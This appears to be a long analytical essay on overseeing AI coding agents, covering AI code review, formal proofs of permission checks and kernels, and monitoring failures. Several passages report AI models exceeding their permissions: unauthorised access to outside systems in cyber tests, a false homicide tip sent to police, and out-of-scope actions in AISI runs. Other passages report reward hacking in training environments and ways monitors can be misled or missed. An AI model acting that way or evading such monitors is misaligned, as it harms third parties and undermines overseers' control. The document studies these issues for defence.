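*Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that code volume at Salesforce rose by about 30% and that changes regularly exceeded 1,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, reading 1,000 lines would take five hours. Yet the time people spent reviewing the largest changes levelled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with those changes, which approval records alone would not show.

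#### Changes with no review on record

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular public GitHub repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had a review that involved a person.

In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and human programmers, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. So the low overall figure for agents probably depends a lot on which projects use them. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's. Telling an agent to fix a failing test counts as human participation in these data, even if the person never read the code.

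Some of the most dramatic figures come from companies that sell tools for this problem. Osmani (2026) collects several in *Agentic Code Review* and warns readers about the conflict of interest. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that as teams adopted more AI, merges without any review rose by 31.3% and the median review took 441.5% longer. The 31.3% is a relative increase, so unreviewed merges could have risen from 10% of all merges to about 13%, for example.

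SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* cites a Sonar survey in which only 48% of developers said they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it. SRLabs sells security audits, and Sonar sells code-checking software.

*Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) reports more mixed results from a survey by LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser. With AI, reviews took longer for 29% of respondents and less time for 24%, and 47% saw no change. Among those whose organisations still required a person to review every line of AI code, 38% were spending more time on review than before.

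Surveys like these can't measure how good reviews are, because respondents who can estimate their hours still don't know how many defects they missed. Dissanayake's participants were confident even when they had missed one. "Reviews take longer" could also mean that there is more code, that people read more carefully, or that changes wait longer before someone opens them. To learn how many defects people miss, a company would have to plant known faults in some changes, or trace later failures back to the reviews where people missed the cause.

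### What AI reviewers find

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers by tracing later failures back in this way. They collected 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people had since confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged. The AI reviewers could explore the project but didn't know there was a bug, and they passed if one of their top five comments identified it.

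The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Each change cost $2.97 to review on average and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%, and newer models may well do better. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI code review through GitHub.

Yang and colleagues also report that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. Both figures depend partly on how they built the benchmark. They credited people with the half of the bugs that people had caught, and the AI found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 points. The 64.2% is more useful because it is the share of bugs missed by human reviewers that the AI caught. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has noticed, so all of these percentages may be too high.

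The median change in the benchmark had 189 changed lines. Divided into changes of that size, Codex's net growth would make about 2,640 changes, which would take people 2,500 hours to read. AI review would cost roughly $8,000, so money is not much of an obstacle to having AI read everything.

AI reviewers have some of the same weaknesses as people. They were less likely to find bugs in larger changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. Their detection rate was also up to 25.5% lower on two very large company repositories than on open-source projects. In the company repositories, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but this explained only a fifth of the gap. The models may have seen the open-source projects in training, which could explain some of the rest.

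Across all runs, the reviewers opened the file containing the bug 95.6% of the time but identified the bug only 56.2% of the time. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only 8% of their steps.

#### False alarms and harmful corrections

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six comments per change, and at most a few of them concerned the known bug. The others could be real problems, trivial complaints or mistakes, and somebody has to check which. If each comment took five minutes to check, the comments on Codex's growth alone would take about 1,300 hours, more than half the time needed to read the code.

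Other evidence on false alarms varies widely. According to Osmani, about 49% of comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, were correct on one benchmark. Anthropic, which also sells an AI reviewer, says its engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The two figures aren't comparable, because engineers may ignore some bad comments without marking them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge that correct code fails to meet its requirements.

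A false alarm does more damage if the reviewer can change the code. In Xiang, Zhang and colleagues' *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A second model read each solution and submitted a final version without running any code.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
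| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The percentages are shares of problems solved. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13 that had been correct. Claude's review helped GPT-5.5 a lot, but the pair still solved slightly fewer problems than Claude alone, at about twice the cost. An owner should therefore let an AI reviewer comment on a permission check but not rewrite it unsupervised.

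AI reviewers can also make a program grow. In the study of 278,790 conversations, adopted suggestions from AI agents added more code and complexity than those from human reviewers. An owner who wants to keep a program small would have to tell the reviewer so and reject additions even when they look useful.

It is unclear whether AI comments help people read code faster. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports that an AI review assistant cut human review time by up to 42% per line. At most, that would raise a reviewer's speed from 200 lines an hour to about 345, assuming they still found as many defects. But Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. SRLabs auditors start by hand and use AI only later, to check for what they missed, because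 sorting through AI findings takes time they need to understand the system.

### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 28% of bugs, about as many as the best AI reviewer in the benchmark. Together they will miss only about 8% (0.28 × 0.28) if their misses are unrelated, but still 28% if they miss the same bugs. A writer and a reviewer can also miss the same bugs, since a model that misses a fault when writing code may miss it again when reviewing the code.

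*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is likely when both models come from the same family and have no outside specification. The reviewer can then only compare the code with itself.

Studies of other tasks show that different models often do make the same mistakes:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Models from the same developer did so more often, and so did more accurate models.
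- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three AI forecasters had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

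Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem for code review, because they offer only a few wrong answers and one is often tempting. A reviewer can also write several comments, so a team can combine what different reviewers found instead of taking a vote.

Evidence from actual reviews is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 samples of Claude's writing, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. But two reviews by the different model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the different model may just be a better reviewer. Most records of the same-model reviews also lack the model's original output, which makes those results harder to trust.

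Yang and colleagues found no advantage in mixing models. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found about 57% of the bugs. Combining three reviews by that model raised this to 61%, and combining reviews by three different models raised it to 60%, both at more than three times the cost. If three such reviewers had missed bugs independently, together they would have found about 92%. Some of the shortfall may be because of the limit of five comments, or because the agent that combined the reviews discarded correct findings.

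Osmani describes an engineer who ran four commercial AI reviewers on the same 146 pull requests. Of the locations they flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. Osmani takes this as a strong argument for using different reviewers. But tools that raise many false alarms would also flag different locations, and the figure doesn't show how many of the flagged locations had bugs.

A model may also rate its own work too highly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models approved insecure code more often when the researchers presented it as the model's own. By contrast, in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents scored 117 research papers, and differences in the agents' overall strictness affected the scores more than any favouring of their own papers. Reviewing in a fresh session that doesn't identify the author is an easy precaution either way.

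The code's author can mislead an AI reviewer, whichever model it runs on. In one case from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, a code comment and the description of the change both described what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, and all the models approved it. That was an honest mistake. A model could write a similar comment on purpose to weaken a monitor, but none of these studies tested a writer that deliberately hides faults.

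Claude Code's monitor already works without the agent's commentary for this reason. An owner could likewise remove comments and descriptions from a change to oversight software before an AI reviewer reads it, and give the reviewer a specification that the model that wrote the code didn't help produce. If that specification is precise enough, a proof checker can check the code against it instead.

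## Machine-checked proof in place of reading the code

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. The proof can be about another program, showing, for example, that a permission check never lets an agent write to a protected file. If the checker accepts the proof, people don't have to read the program or the proof, but they still have to read the specification and trust the checker. An unreliable AI model can write both the program and the proof, because the checker should reject a wrong proof.

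### One permission rule with its proof

In the short `permit` function shown earlier, moving one line would let a trusted user's agent write to a protected file without asking anyone. Here is the same function in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, with a rule attached (the definitions of `Action`, `Rules` and `Verdict` are left out):

```lean
def permit (a : Action) (r : Rules) : Verdict :=
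  if a.tool ∈ r.denied then .deny
  else if a.path ∈ r.guarded then .ask
  else if a.user ∈ r.trusted then .allow
  else .ask

theorem guarded_never_allowed (a : Action) (r : Rules)
    (h : a.path ∈ r.guarded) : permit a r ≠ .allow := by
  unfold permit
  split <;> simp_all
```

The first five lines are the program. The two lines that begin with `theorem` are the specification: for any action and any set of rules, if the action's path is on the guarded list, the verdict is not "allow". The last two lines are the proof, in which Lean takes each outcome of the first `if` separately and simplifies it.

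The theorem covers every combination of tools, paths and users, while a tester can try only some of them. If someone moves the line about trusted users above the line about guarded paths, the theorem becomes false and Lean rejects the file.

The theorem leaves a lot out. A version of `permit` that always returns "deny" would satisfy it too, and so would one that ignores the list of denied tools. The path might still be a symbolic link to somewhere else, and the harness might have a route that runs commands without calling `permit`. Further theorems could cover links and routes, but they would need formal descriptions of the file system and the harness.

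The specification here is almost as long as the program, so it saves an auditor very little reading. Proof saves much more reading when a program is far more complicated than the rule it has to follow.

### seL4 and the price of a complete proof

seL4 is a small operating system kernel that keeps the programs running on it apart. Its developers, at the Australian research institute NICTA, finished proving it correct in July 2009. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, give the sizes and the effort:

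| | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | 2.2 person-years |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | 4 person-months |
| Proof, with its libraries | 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years |

About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools that other projects could reuse. The proof shows that the C code always behaves as the specification describes. So the kernel never crashes, gets stuck in a loop or follows an invalid pointer, even if the programs running on it are malicious.

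The original proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and cache management were correct, and it covered only a single processor core. It also left out the 1,200 lines that start the kernel, so Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified.

Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof found another 144. Most were typos or misreadings of the design, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Slides from NICTA (2009) also report about 150 bugs in the design and about 150 in the specification.

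In 2009, an auditor of seL4 still had to read a 4,900-line specification, about a third the length of the C code when both are in the same notation. Later proofs reduced the amount to read. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports proofs of two much simpler properties: integrity, which means that a program can't change memory without permission, and confidentiality, which means that it can't learn information without permission. Proving integrity took only 7.4 person-months, because the team could prove it about the specification and the earlier proof extended the result to the code.

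The confidentiality proof took about 41 person-months and gives a weaker guarantee. The formal model doesn't include time, so the proof can't rule out one program signalling to another through how long operations take. It also requires almost all hardware interrupts to be off.

#### What changes cost

The two papers describe what it took to repair the proof after changes to the kernel:

| Change | Work to re-prove |
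|---|---|
| Small optimisation, one day to write | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones, one day to write | Under a week |
| Faster route for common messages | 5 person-months |
| Single-use permissions for replies, under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5–2 person-years |

The length of a change was a poor guide to how much proof work it required. The proof relies on more than 150 facts that must remain true after every operation, for example that each reference points to an object of the right type. The single-use permissions broke several of these facts, and the team had to re-prove them for the whole kernel.

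Changes to seL4 are still slow to verify. Proofcraft (2026), the company that now works on the proofs, completed the correctness proof for AArch64, a newer processor family, in 2024, the integrity proof in 2025 and the confidentiality proof in August 2026. The effort of redoing proofs also kept the kernel small, because it gave developers a reason to turn down features that few owners of ordinary software have as strongly. According to the 2014 paper, developers tried out changes in a separate branch and moved them into the main version only after discussing them with the people who would have to redo the proof.

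### Seventeen million lines accepted in a day

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. At 200 lines an hour and four hours a day, one person would need about 86 years to read it. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after four checks:

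1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers by different programmers accepted it.

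Only the first check required people to understand mathematics, and it covered a two-line statement and the definitions behind it. The remaining checks took mostly computer time. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland reports that one checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64.

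The checkers worked from an inert export of the proof because Lean source files can contain programs that run during compilation, which makes a proof by an untrusted author untrusted code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, describes how its writer put Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox before compiling it. His own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores.

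A 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared on November 25. It is over 200 times shorter than the earlier version and also passed the computer checks described in Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The short version is far more useful to people who want to understand the argument, but anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true could rely on either. The number of lines in an AI-written proof is evidently a poor measure of how much had to be proved.

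### Flaws in the checker

Lean has a core component, the kernel, that must approve every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls it small and writes that for years people found very few bugs in it that could let a false proof through. Then, in 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs.

On July 22 the Lean developers fixed one such bug, which a researcher had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel didn't check certain unused parameters in a complicated kind of definition. Anyone who exploited this could prove any statement, true or false. The developers had a fix within an hour of the bug report.

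A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, had also accepted the false proof. It did check the parameters, but it had a different bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, used the case to argue that Lean puts too much into its kernel. He also knew of no instance in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof system's own kernel had missed. That argument became weaker within days, when an OpenAI researcher used a security model to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel and nanoda caught all of them.

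A flaw outside the kernel can also mislead people. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed Lean displaying a nonsensical proof as checked because of a bug in how it cuts up text. The bug affected versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. This is partly why independent checkers are valuable. One of them, nanoda, is written in another language and doesn't run on Lean's support code.

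The developers' longer-term answer is to prove the checkers correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and the reasoning is slightly circular because Lean's official kernel checked the proof. A compiler bug could still break con-leche, so Breitner also had AI translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. A false proof could probably get past both versions only if each had a separate, unrelated fault.

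Lean's kernel had years of expert attention, but AI found several serious bugs in it within weeks. An owner who relies on proofs about oversight software should therefore run several checkers and keep them up to date. This takes little effort, because the checkers need no human time once somebody has set them up.

### What AI has done to the price

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which is about 1.5 million lines per library.

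In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had proved the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions. It put the proof at over three million lines. *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (AI Founders, 2026) gives a figure of 6.5 million in its title, and reports that the work took four weeks and that people wrote 26,000 lines.

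Both projects' proofs cover compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. seL4's developers spent two more person-years extending theirs to compiled code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a Linux program from start to finish, including the standard library inside it.

The proofs for Signal and the 123 libraries cover chosen security properties, while seL4's covers everything the kernel does, so these results don't mean that AI could now repeat seL4 in four weeks. A better comparison is con-leche, a security-critical program with a proof of the one property that matters most. Breitner first asked Claude for a related checker on July 30, while on leave, and abandoned that design after a few weeks. By October 15 con-leche was part of Lean. A separate project to verify a Lean checker by more traditional means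 had been running for years. Breitner is a Lean expert and could build on that project's theory, so a typical engineering team would probably need longer.

seL4's accounts give a rough idea of the possible saving. Its developers estimated in 2009 that a similar kernel with a similar proof would take them 8 person-years. Writing seL4 had taken 2.2 and its formal specifications about 0.6. If AI did all of the proving, about 2.8 person-years would remain, or roughly a third of the estimate, and less if AI also wrote the code. In dollars, the 2014 paper put the whole project at $362 per line and a repeat at $127, so the same reduction would bring a repeat to about $45, before the cost of running the AI.

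The remaining work is mostly deciding what to prove. Humans wrote 26,000 lines for Signal, more than five times the length of seL4's abstract specification. At the security auditors' speed of 62 lines an hour, an independent auditor would need about 420 hours to read them.

Proofs that take little work could matter even more for changes to a program than for its first version. An audit by people goes out of date whenever an agent reorganises the code. If AI can repair the proof overnight and the specification hasn't changed, people have nothing new to read. But if proofs take little work to repair, the owner loses seL4's reason for turning down features. The program may then grow freely, and if each feature needs its own rules, the specification will grow with it.

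AI developers have started using these methods on their own harnesses. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Claude Code used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents. This produced 16 proposed fixes for bugs and timing faults. Tolmach and Klaus, whose firm does verification work, welcome this as a way to find bugs but deny that it shows the kit is correct. The proofs are about a formal model of the code, and someone still has to establish that the model matches the code and that the properties are the right ones.

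### Specifications that are wrong or too long

A wrong specification can be easy to miss. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows zero, which makes it false. Nobody could prove that version, so people would discover the mistake. A wrong specification that can be proved is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a misstated version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version was trivial to prove, and all six kernel checks accepted the proof.

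Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Suppose a company wants to limit how much data an agent uploads, and specifies that "limit minus amount sent" must never fall below zero. With natural numbers this is true however much the agent sends, so a checker would accept a proof of it for a program that enforces no limit.

People may also rely on an English description that differs from the theorem. About 290 of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. By the Xena post's estimate, the code for 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully into a formal language. People can still check one short statement carefully, which is a good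 reason to keep specifications short.

Some specifications can't be short. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, currently needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. The Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the most unusual groups. The module that approves commands in Hermes is 3,200 lines, so a specification as long as either of these would give an auditor more to read than the code does.

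Faults can also lie outside what the specification covers. Ten AI agents built a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct. A post on kirancodes.me describes a later attack on it that found two bugs, neither in the proved code. One was in a part that had no specification, and it let an attacker make the program unavailable. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

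### Which oversight functions have a specification

Oversight software contains parts that people can specify exactly and parts that they can't:

| Part | What a specification can require | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| File limits | No program the agent starts changes a file outside the chosen folder | Whether the folder holds anything the agent shouldn't touch |
| Network rules | Every connection goes to a listed destination | Whether an attacker could misuse a listed destination |
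| Permission rules | A ban overrides every exception, for each part of a command | Whether these are the right bans |
| Logs | Every action has an entry, and the agent can't alter it | Whether the entries would reveal an attack |
| Connection to the monitor | No action that needs approval runs without it | Which actions need approval |
| The monitor's verdict | No complete requirement | Whether the action is harmful |

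Permission rules are probably the easiest place to start. A theorem that the harness checks every part of every command would have become false as soon as Claude Code's developers added the shortcut for commands with more than fifty parts. They would have had to fix the frozen screen another way or openly weaken the requirement.

File limits and logs need a guarantee like seL4's integrity theorem, the stronger of its two security results. Most agents run on Linux, macOS or Windows, which have no such proof, but an agent's whole operating system can run as one component on top of seL4. The 2014 paper describes a network device with two components that each ran a full copy of Linux and shared no memory. The agent could not reach a log kept in a third component if the hardware works and the permissions are set correctly.

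Proving that the agent can't leak data is harder, as the seL4 team found with confidentiality. A network rule can limit where connections go, but an agent with one permitted connection might still encode a secret in the timing of its messages.

"Flag suspicious behaviour" has no complete specification. If a company defined suspicious behaviour as any command on a list, attackers would use other commands, and the monitor would flag some harmless ones. If anyone could write an exact definition, an ordinary filter could apply it and the monitor would not need an AI model.

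A specification for the code around the model could require that the monitor receives the full text of each command and none of the agent's commentary, that nothing runs until the monitor approves it, and that a timeout or a garbled reply counts as a refusal. If all three were proved, a harmful action that needs approval could run only if the model had approved it. The miss rate that the company measures for the model, such as the 17% that Anthropic found for agents overstepping their instructions, would then apply to the whole control. Without the proof, the true rate could be higher, because a crash or a shortcut in the code might let through actions that were never sent to the model.

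## What failures of monitoring software show

Keeping oversight software small helps less if its failures have little to do with size. Companies' incident reports give some evidence on this. They mostly describe monitors that nobody had connected to the relevant activity, wrong settings, and people who acted too slowly. The most detailed report is about ordinary security software rather than an AI agent.

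### CrowdStrike's outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs inside the kernel, where it can see and block almost anything, but a serious fault there stops the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, a faulty Falcon update crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault. CrowdStrike updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the program and, between releases, by sending out detection rules as data files. A part of the program called the Content Interpreter reads these files and applies the rules, so the company can respond to a new kind of attack without changing any code.

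In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The parts of the system disagreed about how many pieces of information such a rule could test:

| Part | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Definitions file, which describes each type of rule | 21 |
| Content Validator, which checks new rules before release | 21 |
| Falcon's code, which collects the values on each computer | 20 |

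The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never tried to read the missing value. One of two new rules sent out on July 19 tested for a specific value in that position. When the interpreter tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule, but its 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st position. The validator relied on the same wrong number as the definitions file, so it passed the new rule. Nobody ran the rule through the interpreter before release, and CrowdStrike did not stage rollouts of these files by sending them to a few computers first.

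The length of Falcon's code probably mattered little, because the missing check belonged in one function, the one that fetches values for the interpreter. An auditor could have found the fault there by starting from the requirement that the interpreter never reads past the end of its list. Complexity better explains the failure, because the same number appeared in several places and nothing kept the copies consistent. Storing the number once would have prevented the mismatch.

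### Rules and prompts that change outside code review

CrowdStrike says its rule files are "configuration data", not code. This is accurate, but the distinction didn't protect anyone because the data determined what the code did. New Windows versions of Falcon go through Microsoft's certification tests with the rule files current at the time, but rules sent out later don't. An audit of a harness has the same gap if the company can change a monitor's prompt without releasing a new version, as OpenAI can with Codex's prompts.

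A mismatch between a prompt and the code around it could be harder to notice than CrowdStrike's. Suppose a monitor's prompt includes an instruction to block uploads to any address that isn't on a trusted list, and the harness inserts the list. A programmer renames the list in the code but forgets to update the prompt template, so the prompt now has a blank where the list should be. Nothing crashes, and the model still returns a verdict on every upload. Users will complain within minutes if the model blocks every upload, but they will have no reason to complain if it treats the restriction as lifted and allows them.

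CrowdStrike's repair could have created a silent failure of this kind. Six days after the outage, it added a check that stops the interpreter from reading past the end of the list. That check alone would have kept the computers running, but the new rule would presumably never have matched anything, so Falcon would have missed the attacks the rule was meant to detect. CrowdStrike therefore also changed the code to supply 21 values.

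The owner of an AI monitor can reduce this risk by testing every new prompt, rule or setting in the real monitor on saved actions whose correct verdicts are known. Codex already does a little of this with the examples in its command rules. A few lines of code can also stop the harness from starting if any slot in the prompt template is empty.

Staged rollout limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. If a faulty rule would crash 5 million computers, sending it first to 1% of them would crash only 50,000. But the other 99% have to wait for protection, possibly during an attack. CrowdStrike now uses staged rollouts anyway and lets customers choose when and where they receive new rules.

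### Monitors that nobody had switched on

In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on that setting as its only layer of defence. The company monitored some high-risk tests live, but in general it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs in the four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene.

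Suitable monitors already existed. Anthropic later tried its monitoring software on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the monitor in Claude Code would have blocked two. But Anthropic had turned off the cybersecurity filters during the original tests to measure the models' capabilities. Making a monitor's code shorter or cleaner does not help with runs the monitor isn't applied to.

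One newer monitor, which examines transcripts after the event, would have missed the most serious incident. Its input included the model's written reasoning, which led it to treat the systems under attack as simulated. Claude Code's monitor never receives the agent's commentary, so the commentary can't cause the same error there. The newer monitor's error came from the choice of what it reads, which an auditor could check by reading a few lines of code.

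In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had left the internet connection open on purpose, as was its standard practice in cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default.

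An incomplete rule contributed to another failure. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and buying things, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The instructions were short enough to read in a minute, but a reader would have had to think of web forms to notice the omission.

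### How long the failures lasted

The false tip arrived on July 18. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, which Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates to October 7. Those 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the submission and to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Their website's records showed that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded, so a much simpler safeguard had limited the harm long before Anthropic contacted them.

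One of the four cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. In July the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It had used an AI agent to search for those transcripts, but the agent missed some. Employees found these while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

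Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. With a small amount of logging code to record whether each run could reach the internet, Anthropic could have answered its original question with a simple database query and avoided much of the AI review.

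People don't always act quickly on a fast alarm. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's forbidden behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. An agent can take thousands of actions in that time. A faster monitor could have shortened the total delay by at most 15 minutes.

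Human reviewers at Anthropic have also dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so faulty training tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. This may catch more faults, but it gives reviewers more work per warning, and they were already short of time.

### Where untidy code was part of the problem

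Those training tasks are the clearest case of growth contributing to a failure. Anthropic trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments, practice tasks that reward the model for good results. A faulty environment may let the model earn the reward by cheating, so Anthropic had built software to check the environments. It started with a handful of classifiers and later reviewed every environment automatically.

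By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. People had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and problems accumulated faster than they could fix them. This matches the prediction in the pessimistic argument about oversight software, but here there were too many environments for the people checking them, and the checking software may not have been very long.

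Anthropic also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning from monitors. It traced the accident to several wrong settings in the software that runs the environments. While investigating, it found other problems "born from messy code accumulating over time".

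In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use. Environments must now follow an agreed specification, and repaired ones must be recertified before they return to training. This was a large-scale example of Lehman's anti-regressive work, and Anthropic had to halt new work to do it.

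Anthropic didn't publish the length of the old or new software, so outsiders can't tell whether the rebuilding made it smaller. Anthropic suspects that the clean-up prevented worse incidents and that faults the clean-up missed contributed to the ones that occurred.

### A packaging error that came back

On March 31, 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that Anthropic had published Claude Code's full source code by mistake. The release included a source map, a file that lets programmers reconstruct the original code from the compressed version that users install. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that people copied the code to several public repositories within hours.

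Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and denied that anyone had breached its security. In its full statement, quoted by TechSpot, the company also said that the release exposed no customer data or credentials and promised measures to prevent a repeat. But according to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*, Anthropic had already fixed a similar exposure in 2025, and the problem returned in version 2.1.88.

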